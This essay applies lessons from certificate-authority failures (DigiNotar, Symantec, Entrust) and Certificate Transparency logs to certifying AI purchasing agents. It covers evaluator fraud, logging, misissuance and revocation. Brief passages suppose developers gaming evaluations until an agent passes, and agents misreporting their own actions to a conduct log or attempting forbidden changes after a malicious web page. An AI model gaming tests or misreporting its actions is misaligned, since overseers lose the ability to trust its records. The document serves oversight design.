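The best-documented case of a hacked certifier is DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that grew out of a collaboration of notaries. It issued certificates for ordinary websites and for government services such as vehicle registration. The security company Fox-IT investigated the attack, and *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) presents its final findings.

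The intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011 and worked through the network to the CA servers by 1 July. Those servers stood in a room with a hand scanner, PIN codes and interlocking doors, but these controls did not prevent access over the network. On 10 July the intruder signed a false certificate for Google's sites.

DigiNotar's automatic test for comparing the certificates it had issued with its office records had stopped working. When the test was running again on 19 July, it found certificates that nobody had ordered. Staff began revoking them, but the intruder made another 124 the next day. DigiNotar hired a security firm, revoked more certificates and by the end of July believed it had contained the problem. It did not tell the public, even after finding on 28 July that someone in Iran had checked the status of a false certificate.

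DigiNotar had also missed a certificate for Google's sites, because the intruder had deleted the record. From 4 August, attackers used this certificate on a large scale to pose as Google to people in Iran, which probably let them read email and steal passwords. On 28 August, a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google forum that Chrome had blocked the site. Chrome had an additional check for Google's certificates, so it rejected one that other browsers would have accepted. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, almost six weeks after it had discovered the intrusion.

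IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* recounts that DigiNotar's parent company announced the breach on 30 August and expected the impact on this part of the business to be "minimal". On 3 September the Dutch state withdrew its trust in DigiNotar and took over its operations. Browser makers that still trusted the company soon dropped it, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

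Some figures in the final report differ from those in Fox-IT's interim report, Prins (2011), *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*.

| | Interim report | Final report | Most likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certificates | 531, with no sign of more | 531, in a "non-exhaustive" list | At least 531 |
| Share of the attack in Iran | Over 99% of addresses | 95% | Nearly all the victims |
| DigiNotar discovers the intrusion | 19 June in the timeline, 19 July in the text | 19 July | 19 July |
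| DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate | 29 July in one place, 29 August in others | 29 August | 29 August |

The number of false certificates is unknown because DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled. Fox-IT recovered 333 of the 531 known false certificates and knew of the other 198 only from log entries. It also found 236 serial numbers that matched no certificate it had recovered. Some of these probably belong to the 198, but others could belong to false certificates that nobody has seen, or result from software errors. On one server, logging had stopped for eight hours. Hoogstraaten and colleagues therefore warn that a log without suspicious entries proved nothing.

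The estimate of about 300,000 victims comes from the 298,140 internet addresses from which browsers checked with DigiNotar that the Google certificate was still valid. The estimate is rough, because several people can share an address and one person can use several. The final report's figure of 95 per cent for Iran refers sometimes to addresses and sometimes to requests. The report also counts about 6,000 addresses outside Iran, which would be only 2 per cent of the total. A sample of these foreign addresses were mostly relays that hide a user's location, so many of their users were probably in Iran too.

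The June date for the discovery must be a mistake, since no false certificates existed before 10 July. *DigiNotar audit* (Frantzen, 2011) repeated the date the day after the interim report appeared. The error made the company's silence look a month longer than it was.

DigiNotar had passed independent audits every year. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, notes that DigiNotar's website displayed an auditor's statement that the company met the European standard. Yet Prins found that a single weak password gave access to all the CA servers, the public web servers ran outdated software, and none of the servers examined had antivirus protection.

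Ryan Hurst, who writes the blog Unmitigated Risk, attributes such failures to the way audits are done. Auditors examine a sample at one point in time, the audited company chooses the scope, and the auditors often focus more on whether a policy exists than on whether the system works. SSLMate records a failure similar to DigiNotar's at WoSign, whose annual audit didn't mention a certificate that WoSign knew it had wrongly issued.

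A root programme for agents should treat a clean audit as weak evidence that an evaluator is secure. It could hire people to attack the evaluator's systems. It could also require a daily comparison of signed certificates with test records, run on a computer that the signing system can't alter. DigiNotar's version of this check exposed the intrusion as soon as the check was working.

### How root programmes punish a CA

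A root programme can block a particular key, remove a CA altogether, or reject certificates that the CA issues after a certain date, but it can't fine the CA. Google set a cut-off date for new certificates from Entrust, a large CA based in North America, although it did not claim that Entrust had been hacked or had helped an attacker.

Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures, unkept promises to improve, and no measurable progress as grounds for rejecting new Entrust certificates. Chrome would still accept those whose earliest timestamp from a public log was no later than 11 November 2024, so existing customers could wait until their certificates expired before changing certificate authorities (CAs). Because the date comes from a log, a CA can't avoid the cut-off by backdating certificates, a method WoSign had used. In *Upcoming change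 for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, Dickson (2024) told Entrust that the decision was firm but that the company might regain trust through genuine change.

In May 2025 Google announced the same measure against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, with a cut-off of 31 July. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gives similar grounds and calls the pattern a "loss of integrity". The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) adds that if the two broke more rules in the meantime, Google might remove them sooner or limit the names they could certify.

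In Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, Hurst argues that browsers rarely distrust a certificate authority (CA) over a single incident. CAs usually lose trust after they fail to find the real cause of a problem, repeat it, or don't carry out the repairs they promised. The Entrust case fits this account well. Let's Encrypt has also been late to revoke certificates, but it handled the problem openly and browsers continued to trust it. Punishment is still uneven. *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, by Serrano, Hadan and Camp, drew on more than 1,300 incidents, examined 379 in detail, and found repeat offenders that browsers continued to trust.

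Browsers distrust a CA roughly once a year. Hurst calculates one case every 1.23 years, but the accompanying list has 14 cases from 2011 to 2024, which would be closer to one a year. One entry is doubtful because it cites trade associations for online shops and doesn't clearly identify a CA.

On 17 October 2026, a researcher reported that eight keys belonging to parts of the Indian certificate authority eMudhra contained almost no randomness. Anyone who noticed could work out the private keys and sign certificates for any website, without breaking into anything. Chrome blocked the keys at once, and Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) notes that users didn't have to restart their browsers. According to EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026), eMudhra first estimated that about 30,000 certificates needed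 replacing.

Google removed one of eMudhra's two root certificates from Chrome's list and asked how the company generated and managed its keys. EMudhra announced that it was leaving the global website certificate business, but didn't satisfy Google that its other keys were safe. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* explains that Google then set a cut-off for the remaining root. Google had immediately blocked the keys known to be bad, and it chose the gentler cut-off because it only had doubts about the others.

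In a much less alarming case, Google found that certificates under the root of Firmaprofesional, a Spanish CA, broke Chrome's rule of one purpose per root. In its report on Mozilla's Bugzilla, a public tracker for such incidents, Firmaprofesional accepted a cut-off of 30 September 2026 and said it would ask browser makers to remove the root.

### CAs that are too large to remove

DigiNotar had only about 50 employees, but removing it was disruptive. The Dutch authorities at first persuaded browser makers to keep trusting its government certificates. After the scale of the attack became clear, the government advised citizens to go back to pen and paper for official business. DigiNotar revoked most of its remaining public certificates in November 2011, but left the tax administration's in use because the tax authorities had accepted the risk.

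Browser makers might find it almost impossible to drop a larger CA overnight. In March 2011 an attacker obtained nine false certificates through partners of Comodo, which had roughly a quarter of the world market. ENISA suggested that a CA of that size might be too large to fail, and browser makers kept Comodo. Its size may not have been the only reason, since Comodo, unlike DigiNotar, could identify all of the false certificates.

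Symantec's certificates were harder to reject because it was one of the world's largest certificate authorities. In 2017, Google concluded that Symantec had supervised its partners badly and that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt. Symantec replied that only 127 were faulty and called Google's statements exaggerated. Chrome still rejected Symantec's older certificates from April 2018 and the rest from that October. Meanwhile, Symantec sold the business to DigiCert, which issued replacements.

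So a root programme can remove a very large CA if it allows a long transition and a competitor can take over the customers. The disadvantage is that, for more than a year, people kept relying on certificates that Google considered doubtful.

The transition would be harder for agents than for websites. A CA can check control of a domain in minutes, while an evaluator may need weeks to test an agent. If a dominant evaluator had certified 600 agents and its competitors could test 50 a month between them, replacing the certificates would take a year. Continuing to accept older certificates would also be harder to defend. Entrust's existing certificates were probably accurate, since the complaint was mostly about its compliance with the rules, but if an evaluator has been inventing results, its existing certificates are in doubt.

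A root programme could prepare by requiring evaluators to keep test records in a common format and a copy of each agent version they test. Another evaluator could then take over and retest the agents, starting with those that handle the most money. Shops could temporarily set lower spending limits for the rest. It would also help if no evaluator tested most of the agents in a market.

### Who notices a false certificate

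In most of these cases, somebody outside the CA discovered the problem or forced it into the open. On the web, the owner of the domain name is usually best placed to do this. Northgate knows which certificates it has requested, so it can recognise one it didn't request. It also has a strong reason to complain, because an impostor could rob its customers. Google was unusually well placed in 2011 because it owned both the domain name and a browser that could check for false certificates.

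None of this works for a false behavioural certificate. If an evaluator wrongly certifies that Northgate's agent passed its tests, Northgate gains customers. It may not know the result is wrong, and if it does, it has little reason to report it. Customers and shops are harmed, but they see only their own transactions and can rarely trace a leaked card number to the agent.

Northgate would still object to some false certificates, such as one in its name for somebody else's agent or one that wrongly reported a failure, but it would probably stay silent about a mistake in its favor.

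Card companies can detect an agent that leaks card numbers more easily than individual victims can. They already compare stolen cards to find a shop that all the owners used, and they could look for a common agent in the same way if each purchase record also named the agent. If a popular agent leaked 100 card numbers a day, the victims would not know about one another, but the pattern might be visible in the pooled data. This method works only for harm that leaves a financial trace, so it would miss an agent that revealed a firm's purchasing plans to a competitor.

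### Substitutes for a victim who complains

**Incident reports.** ENISA criticised DigiNotar mainly for staying silent about its breach, and recommended that companies in such an important position report serious incidents quickly. Microsoft's root programme requires CAs to report within 24 hours, according to Serrano and colleagues. A root programme for agents could require the same of evaluators, and could also require Northgate to report leaks to its evaluator. Companies have to be better off reporting an incident than concealing it, so it matters that Let's Encrypt kept its place after disclosing its mistakes. A reporting rule still won't reveal incidents that an evaluator hasn't noticed or dishonestly conceals.

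An employee who knows that the evaluator ran 3,000 purchases but reported 30,000 could expose a fraud that no outsider would detect. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. A similar reward and protection against dismissal could encourage whistleblowers at evaluators. These measures would help less at an evaluator with five employees, where the owner could easily guess who had talked.

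Outside researchers exposed the weak keys at eMudhra and the careless checks at WoSign. A root programme could encourage similar work by paying a bounty to anyone who makes a certified agent break its claim, using test cards so that no customer loses money. The bounty has to cover the cost of the search. Finding a failure that occurs once in 10,000 purchases takes 10,000 attempts on average, or $1,000 at 10 cents each. Bounties are better suited to clever attacks, which may succeed nearly every time once somebody discovers them. A successful bounty claim shows that an agent can fail, but not whether the evaluator did anything wrong.

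**Retests by a rival.** A competing evaluator has the skill to find mistakes and something to gain by publishing them. It might also exaggerate, so it should have to release its records. Some disagreement is normal. Suppose the original evaluator found no leaks in 30,000 purchases and a rival finds k leaks in 10,000. If the agent leaks at the same rate in both tests and the purchases are independent, each leak had a one in four chance of falling in the rival's share of the 40,000 purchases. The chance that all of them did is

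(1/4)^k

This is 25 per cent for one leak, about 6 per cent for two and 1.6 per cent for three, so three leaks would justify an investigation but one would not. The original result could still be honest if the rival used better attacks. The greater danger is that rivals will agree to leave one another alone, so somebody else should choose at least some of the certificates they retest.

**Liability to relying parties.** Liability makes evaluators more careful and gives shops and customers a reason to investigate. But a victim who doesn't know which agent leaked the card number can't sue anyone, so liability depends on the other methods to uncover the facts. Liability would work better if courts presumed that an evaluator with missing test records had not done the tests. Fox-IT reasoned similarly about DigiNotar, whose logs were unreliable, and concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate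 from the compromised CAs.

Pooled payment data and random retests seem the most promising ways to detect false certificates for purchasing agents, because neither depends on the honesty of the evaluator or the developer. Whistleblowers are more important for detecting invented test results, which a retest may not expose if the agent happens to perform well.

### What should count as misissuance

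Suppose an evaluator tests Northgate's agent properly in October, and the agent leaks a card number in December. If every such leak counted as a misissuance, evaluators would be punished for bad luck, and they would probably refuse difficult agents or sign statements too vague to be wrong. But if an evaluator only had to follow the written procedure, it could keep using an outdated test that it knew any competent thief could defeat.

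A usable definition would look at the moment of signing. A behavioural certificate is misissued if, when the certifier signed it, at least one of the following was true:

1. It contained a false statement, for instance about the number of tests or the version tested.
2. The certifier had broken the rules for testing or signing, or had not kept the records needed to show that it followed them.
3. The claim went further than the evidence supported, taking into account what the certifier knew or would have learned from the required checks.

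| What happens | Misissued? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks once in December after an honest test. | No | No leaks in 30,000 purchases is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 10,000. |
| The agent leaks, and the certificate promised that it never would. | Yes | No number of tests supports that promise. |
| The evaluator ran 3,000 purchases but reported 30,000, and the agent never leaks. | Yes | The certificate contains a false statement. |
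| The evaluator skipped half the required attacks, and the agent never leaks. | Yes | The evaluator broke the procedure. |
| A dishonest seller invents a new attack in November. | No | The evaluator could not have tested for it in October. |
| The evaluator knew in September of an attack that worked on the agent, and left it out. | Yes | The evaluator ignored evidence against its own claim. |

By this definition, the promise that the agent will never leak is a misissuance from the day the evaluator signs it, even if no leak occurs. A correctly issued certificate can still become unsafe to rely on. The November attack would be a reason to withdraw the certificate but not to punish the evaluator.

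The third condition will cause the most disputes, because an attack that seems obscure in October can look obvious after a theft in December. A root programme could reduce this hindsight bias by publishing a dated list of known attacks. Evaluators would have to test for every attack listed for at least 30 days and any other they knew to be effective against the agent. Somebody would have to keep the list current, and dishonest sellers would read it too, so details of unrepaired weaknesses might have to stay confidential.

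Judging certificates one at a time would also miss a careless evaluator, because it could blame each wrong pass on luck. By the rule of three, an agent that leaks in 1 of every 10,000 purchases has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 30,000 purchases. An honest evaluator that tested 200 such agents would therefore pass about ten of them by luck. If 40 had passed, luck would be a very poor explanation, even if each file looked acceptable on its own. A root programme can make this comparison only if it knows how many agents failed as well as how many passed, so evaluators should have to report every test they begin.

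## Public logs of certificates and what they can reveal

If evaluators have to report every test they begin, a public log is a natural place for the reports. After the attack on DigiNotar, engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, called transparency logs, that have held website certificates since 2013. The operator of a transparency log can add entries but can't remove or alter one without detection.

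The logs proposed in *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) are meant to ensure that interested people, especially the owner of the domain name, can find out when a CA has signed a false certificate. They don't stop the CA from signing it.

### From the CA to the browser

Suppose Northgate orders a certificate for its website. Certificate Transparency's official site describes the steps:

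1. The CA checks that Northgate controls the web name. It then creates a precertificate, which has the same contents as the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
2. The CA sends the precertificate to several logs.
3. Each log immediately returns a signed timestamp. This is the operator's promise to add the entry within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
4. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and sends it to Northgate.
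5. When a customer visits the site, the browser checks the timestamps as well as the CA's signature.
6. Monitors, which are services that read every new entry, alert Northgate to any certificate for its name.

The final certificate must contain timestamps that the CA can't get until it submits something to a log, so the CA submits a precertificate first. Laurie and colleagues count a false precertificate as a misissuance in itself. Logs accept only entries that trace back to a known root certificate, which keeps out spam and identifies the CA responsible for a bad certificate.

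CAs log certificates because browsers require timestamps from the logs. Chrome's policy requires two timestamps for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and three for a longer one, from at least two different log operators. A CA that skips the logs doesn't violate that policy, but Chrome rejects the certificate, so few websites would want it. Google's root programme went further in 2026 and required CAs to log every website certificate from 15 June. DigiCert now logs its test certificates too.

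### A tree with four entries

The operator of a log might want to delete an embarrassing entry. Logs make this detectable with a Merkle tree, which condenses any number of entries into a single hash. Take a log with four certificates, A, B, C and D, where C is Northgate's. Write H for the hash function. The log's software hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left:

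left = H(H(A), H(B))

right = H(H(C), H(D))

root = H(left, right)

The operator signs the root and publishes it. To prove that C is in the log, the operator gives Northgate two hashes, H(D) and left. Northgate hashes C, its own certificate, combines that hash with H(D) to produce right, and then combines left with right. If the result equals the signed root, C is in the log, because nobody can feasibly construct a different certificate that leads to the same root. This is called an inclusion proof, and Northgate can check it without downloading A, B or D.

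A proof for a log with n entries needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, so doubling the number of entries adds only one hash. Since 2^30 is about 1.07 billion, a proof for a billion entries takes 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. The web needs proofs this small because its logs have taken in more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013, according to Certificate Transparency's home page.

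A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose an auditor saved the root of the four-entry log, and the log now has eight entries. The operator supplies one hash that covers the four new entries. The auditor combines it with the saved root, and the result should match the new root. If the operator had removed B, the left half of the tree would have a different hash, and the result wouldn't match. Other log sizes can require longer proofs, but a proof for a log of a billion entries never exceeds 31 hashes.

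A dishonest operator can still keep two trees. It could show Northgate's monitor one without the false certificate, and show a customer under attack one that contains it. Each tree would pass every consistency check against its own past. The two readers would discover the fraud only if they compared roots, so the designers of Certificate Transparency wanted monitors and auditors to exchange what they had seen. Chrome's rule about two operators also helps, since an attacker would have to corrupt both. Google also monitors the logs. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes software that checks whether each log is available, includes the certificates it should and has a consistent tree.

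### Twelve certificates that Cloudflare missed

Cloudflare runs certificate logs and a monitor that warns customers about certificates they didn't request. Yet it missed twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the best-known address of its own lookup service.

Fina, the Croatian CA, issued the first of the twelve certificates on 18 February 2024 and revoked it 33 minutes later. It issued the last on 26 August 2025. One lasted 78 seconds, and another stayed valid for more than three months. Anyone could have found all twelve in the public logs.

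The twelve certificates didn't look like the work of a careful attacker. The one Cloudflare reproduces named a fictional company, TEST D.D., and most of the domain names in the twelve weren't registered to anyone. Fina said it was testing its systems and had entered the IP addresses incorrectly. It also said that the private keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare couldn't verify this.

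An attacker could have misused one of these certificates only with its private key, a way to intercept traffic, and a victim whose device trusted Fina. Microsoft's was the only large root store that included Fina, though an EU trust service provider also trusted it. Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack but admits that it probably would not have seen interception close to the victim.

Cloudflare blames three failures of its own. Its alert system didn't work for certificates issued to IP addresses. Its filters were too crude, and it has too many names and certificates for staff to review them all by hand. It also hadn't turned on alerts for all its domains because they were so noisy.

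Outsiders eventually raised the alarm. Somebody posted about the certificates on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare received private reports on 2 and 3 September and misjudged both. It responded to a message on a public mailing list later on 3 September, and within about ten hours Microsoft was blocking the certificates. The next morning, Fina revoked those still valid.

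Cloudflare calls the detection "a lucky one". Browsers require timestamps showing that a certificate was logged, but most programs that use Cloudflare's lookup service don't. If Fina had left the certificates out of the logs, they would have worked just as well with those programs on any device that trusted Fina.

Google is developing a design that would remove this element of luck. Its *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes Merkle Tree Certificates, in which a CA signs the root of a tree that may cover millions of websites. A site then sends the browser a proof that the tree includes its certificate, rather than a chain of signatures, so a certificate can't exist outside the tree. Google plans to begin with experienced log operators in early 2027.

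### Who would read a log of agents

A log entry helps only if someone with a reason to care reads it and can pick it out from the others. Cloudflare had a strong reason to look and ran its own monitor, but it still took more than 18 months to notice the problem. Northgate would have much less reason to look, because it would profit from a wrong pass.

The likely readers of a public certificate log are rival evaluators, insurers, payment networks and researchers. Their job would be harder than that of a website owner, who searches a log of website certificates for one name and can easily recognise a false certificate. An insurer, for example, would have to notice that agents tested by one evaluator pass unusually often and then cause unusually many claims. This takes skilled people, who have to be paid. If 5,000 companies each certified a new version every week, the log would gain 260,000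 certificates a year. A $10 fee on each would raise $2.6 million, which could fund several independent monitors.

That is also a tiny log compared with the web's certificate logs, so it would have room for much more information about each certificate than they hold.

### What to put in the log

For Northgate's agent, the log could contain six kinds of entry.

| Entry | Contents | What a reader could notice |
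|---|---|---|
| Start of a test | Evaluator, product, hash of the agent, planned protocol and date | A test that never produced a result |
| Funding | Who chose the evaluator, who paid, and any other business between them | An evaluator that depends on one client |
| Result | "Leaked payment data in 0 of 30,000 test purchases", any departures from the plan, and a hash of the full records | A plan that changed halfway through |
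| Certificate | The exact claim, the hash of the agent and the expiry date | A claim that goes further than the result |
| Incident | Date, type and size of a confirmed leak, and the version involved | An evaluator whose certified agents often leak |
| Withdrawal | Date and reason | A certificate that shops should stop accepting |

The strictest rule should apply to the start of the test, because failures would otherwise go unreported. Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers reject unlogged ones, but no shop will ask Northgate to present a failed test. The evaluator therefore has to make a log entry before anyone knows the result. Shops' software would accept a certificate only if it came with two timestamps, one from before the test and one from the signing. If an entry had no result after, say, 60 days, readers of the log could treat the test as abandoned and ask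 the evaluator why.

Medical researchers already register trials in advance for this reason. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a similar protocol for AI evaluations. Under this protocol, evaluators should explain any departures from the registered plan and file a final report.

A small tool for the first step already exists. Manifund's *PRML* explains that an evaluator fills in nine fields about the planned test, hashes them, and has an independent authority timestamp the hash. According to the tool's page on PyPI, a directory of software, this doesn't show that the test took place after the timestamp. An evaluator could run a test in secret and register the plan only if it liked the outcome. For simulated purchases, the root programme could prevent this fairly simply by publishing a random number after each registration and requiring the evaluator to generate the purchases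 from it, so that results from an earlier run wouldn't match.

The log also needs to outlast the certificates. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, announced that Let's Encrypt would shut down its older type of log entirely on 28 February 2026, after moving to a newer one. Losing an old log is tolerable on the web, where certificates expire within months. Old entries for AI agents remain useful, because an evaluator's record becomes more informative over time and a customer may sue long after a certificate has expired. Several independent organisations should therefore keep full copies of the log.

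### Abuses that the log would and would not expose

A public log would make secret certificates nearly worthless, because a customer's software would reject any certificate that had no timestamps. Otherwise, an evaluator might give Northgate a generous certificate to show to one important customer while hiding it from Northgate's competitors.

Backdating a certificate would be as difficult as it is on the web. Even a log operator who agreed to help an evaluator would have to insert an entry into a part of the tree whose root other people had already saved.

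The greatest benefit would be against shopping for a lenient certifier, or just a lucky result. Suppose Northgate's agent leaks in 1 purchase in 10,000, so that it has about a 5 per cent chance of passing an honest test of 30,000 purchases. If Northgate can hide its failures and try ten times, the chance that it passes at least once is

1 − 0.95^10

or about 40 per cent. A shop would see only the clean result. With the log, it would also see nine failed tests and nearly 30 leaks in 300,000 purchases, which is good evidence of the true rate.

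Northgate could try to disguise its earlier attempts by changing one word of the agent's instructions, which produces a new hash, or by having a sister company submit the next application. The entry should therefore name the product and the legal entity behind it, and link each version to the one before. Northgate could also test the agent privately until it expected to pass, which is good if it fixes the agent's problems but harmful if it only learns how to pass the test.

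The log wouldn't expose a bad test that the evaluator recorded honestly. If the evaluator used only attacks that every developer had known about for two years, each entry would be true and the certificate would still be weak. An expert reading the protocol might notice the weakness, but a shop's software wouldn't detect it. Readers also can't tell from the log whether the evaluator really ran 30,000 purchases.

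Google is exploring a system for website certificates in which the proof that an applicant controlled a domain name stays public permanently, so that anyone can repeat the check. The equivalent for agents would be to publish the records of all 30,000 purchases and let anyone count the leaks, but there are some good reasons not to.

### Secrets, leaked tests and privacy

Northgate would object first, because its instructions and choice of suppliers may be what makes its agent better than a competitor's. A public list of failed tests could also embarrass a company that had found and fixed a problem, and might make developers reluctant to volunteer for difficult tests. The log can reduce the embarrassment by showing the later pass next to the failure, but some is unavoidable if failures are to have any consequences.

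Publishing the test purchases would let developers train their agents on them, and dishonest sellers would get a collection of attacks that work.

Customers' privacy is less of a problem for tests, since an evaluator can use invented customers. Incident reports concern real people, however, and nobody can delete a name from the log unnoticed, because the log is designed to make deletions obvious. An incident entry should therefore include the number of victims and the type of data, but nothing that identifies the victims.

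Partial disclosure answers many of these objections. The evaluator publishes a hash of the confidential material and reveals the material only to people who need it. Those people can check that it matches the hash, so the evaluator can't rewrite its records after a complaint. If an entry contained only the hash of a customer's name, a stranger could hash likely names until one matched. To prevent this, the evaluator must add a long random value to the name before hashing and keep that value secret too.

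A Merkle tree also lets the evaluator reveal some records while keeping the rest secret. Suppose the evaluator builds a tree from the records of its 30,000 test purchases and logs only the root. An inspector later picks 100 purchases at random, and the evaluator hands over those records, each with an inclusion proof of 15 hashes. The other 29,900 stay secret. If the evaluator had faked 3 per cent of the records, the sample would have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.97^100) of including at least one fake. The inspector would still have to recognise it, perhaps by repeating the purchase with a stored copy of the agent.

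Evaluators can publish tests they no longer use. Readers could then judge how demanding the tests were and choose a better evaluator, though this would come too late for shops that had already relied on the certificates.

Even a log of hashes will reveal some information. Certificate logs already reveal the names of internal systems that companies never meant to make public. A competitor could use the dates of Northgate's entries to work out how often the company releases a new version and perhaps when it is in trouble.

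### Standards that already exist

The technical basis for such a log already exists. The IETF has generalised Certificate Transparency in a project called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues set out the design in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, which became a Proposed Standard in June 2026. They wrote it with software in mind, but the log can accept signed statements about almost anything.

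An evaluator would sign a statement, such as a test result, and submit it to a "transparency service", which runs the log. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, which could require a funding declaration with every result. It then adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt. The receipt contains proof that the entry is already in the log, whereas a web certificate log's timestamp is a promise to add the entry later. A shop can check the receipt without contacting the service. The policy must also be logged, so the operator can't secretly relax it for a favoured evaluator.

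Several parties can make conflicting statements about the same product. If one evaluator finds no leaks and a rival later finds three, both results can stay on record, and each shop decides which evaluator to believe.

Birkholz and colleagues warn that registration proves only who made a statement, and that an issuer may register some statements and withhold others. They advise rejecting any statement without a receipt. This works for certificates but does not reveal failed tests that an issuer withholds, so an agent log would still need a rule that tests be registered in advance.

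The surrounding standards are less mature. In late November 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed the specification for communicating with these services as being with the editors and awaiting publication. It also listed 39 related documents, many of them individual drafts about AI agents. One applies PRML's advance registration to SCITT, and another covers logs that hold only hashes. Most are months old, and their authors have not yet agreed on a common format.

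Similar work on AI models could guide how the agent is hashed. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) proposes that publishers of open models sign them with Sigstore, an existing system for signing open-source software and recording the signatures publicly. The evaluator could then confirm that the model it received from Northgate was the one the developer had released, not a tampered copy.

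### Logs of what agents do

A certificate log would show what an evaluator found in October, but not what Northgate's agent bought on a particular Tuesday in November. That would require a log of the agent's conduct, which is the subject of many of the SCITT drafts. *VAP Framework* (2026), another individual draft, proposes common requirements for records of AI decisions.

Jing Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, argues that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of everything an agent does on their own computer. Zhang built a program called PunkGo to keep this record. The agent submits each action to PunkGo, which checks whether the agent has permission, asks the user to approve certain risky actions, and adds the action to a Merkle tree. Recording an action typically takes about a millisecond. In a log of 10,000 actions, the proof that a given action is included consists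 of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. When Zhang changed an old entry directly in the database, the entry's hash no longer matched the tree.

The log has important gaps. PunkGo doesn't carry out the actions itself, so it records what the agent reports having done. If the agent reports one email and sends two, the log will contain one. PunkGo also leaves out actions that it refuses. An agent could try a hundred times to change a forbidden file after reading a malicious web page, and none of the attempts would appear in the permanent log. Zhang left refusals out deliberately and notes that they would be easy to add. Refusals would be among the most useful entries for a certifier.

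PunkGo also can't protect the log from someone who fully controls the computer, who could stop the program, edit the database and rebuild the whole tree. This matters little when the computer belongs to the user, who has no reason to falsify a private record. But Northgate runs its agent on its own servers, and it would be the suspect in any dispute about a leak.

A log of conduct also raises a much more serious privacy problem than a log of certificates, because it contains everything the customer bought. Zhang suggests encrypting each person's entries with a separate key. Destroying that key would make the entries unreadable without changing the tree, which contains hashes of the encrypted text. Zhang hasn't implemented this yet.

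The two logs should therefore be separate. The certificate log should be public, with entries from evaluators and other known organisations. The conduct log should stay private, and Northgate should open the relevant part to a customer, an insurer or a court after something goes wrong. A shop shouldn't assume that an agent behaves well because it has a conduct log, since a careless agent's log can also be accurate.

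Northgate could make its private log of conduct more trustworthy by publishing the log's root in a public log every evening. The root is only 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about the purchases. If a customer complained on Friday and Northgate deleted an entry from Tuesday, the remaining entries would no longer match Tuesday's root.

Northgate could still never log an action in the first place. Shops can prevent this for their own orders by asking for an inclusion proof the next day. But nobody would ask for proof that the log includes a message sending the card number to a thief, so the software that records the agent's messages should run where Northgate can't alter it, such as in an attested enclave.

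## Withdrawing a certificate when the agent or the evidence changes

An evaluator can sign an accurate certificate for Northgate's agent in October, but by November it may mislead shops if Northgate has added a tool or a researcher has published a new attack. Somebody then has to withdraw the certificate.

Revoking a certificate means withdrawing it before its end date. A certificate expires on the date written in it, and no decision is needed. Distrust applies to the issuer and affects all its clients, whereas revocation affects only one certificate.

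Nobody can take back a signature, so a revoked certificate looks the same as it did before. Anyone relying on it has to learn about the withdrawal some other way, and this has been a problem on the web for decades.

### Revocation lists and online checks

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list. Each CA signs and publishes a list of the certificates it has revoked, with dates and sometimes reasons, and browsers download it. But Ristić (2025) points out in *The Slow Death of OCSP* that a person may visit sites certified by many CAs in one day and would need a fresh copy of every list. There are now about 3,000 lists, totaling 300 MB.

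The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), standardised in 1999, let a browser ask the CA about a single certificate. This saved bandwidth, but it revealed to the CA which site the person was about to visit. The requests were usually unencrypted, so others on the network could read them too. The answers were also less current than they seemed, because CAs prepared them in advance. Ristić checked several popular CAs and found that their answers stayed valid for about seven days.

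Browser makers also had to decide what to do when an OCSP request got no response. A browser that blocks the connection (a "hard fail") makes working sites unreachable whenever the CA's server breaks down. Most browser makers therefore chose the "soft fail", which lets the connection through. But an attacker who can impersonate a site can often interfere with the victim's other traffic, including the OCSP request. If the attacker blocks that request, the browser accepts the certificate even if it has been revoked. Chrome stopped using OCSP for ordinary checks in 2012.

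With stapling, the website fetched the signed answer and sent it with its certificate. This solved the privacy problem, but an attacker could leave the answer out. A certificate could carry an instruction for browsers to reject it if the answer was missing, but Chrome and Safari never supported this. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* adds that popular web servers handled stapling in ways that could take a site offline.

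### Better lists and shorter lifetimes

Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025, mainly for privacy reasons, and now publishes revocation information only in revocation lists. At its peak that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*).

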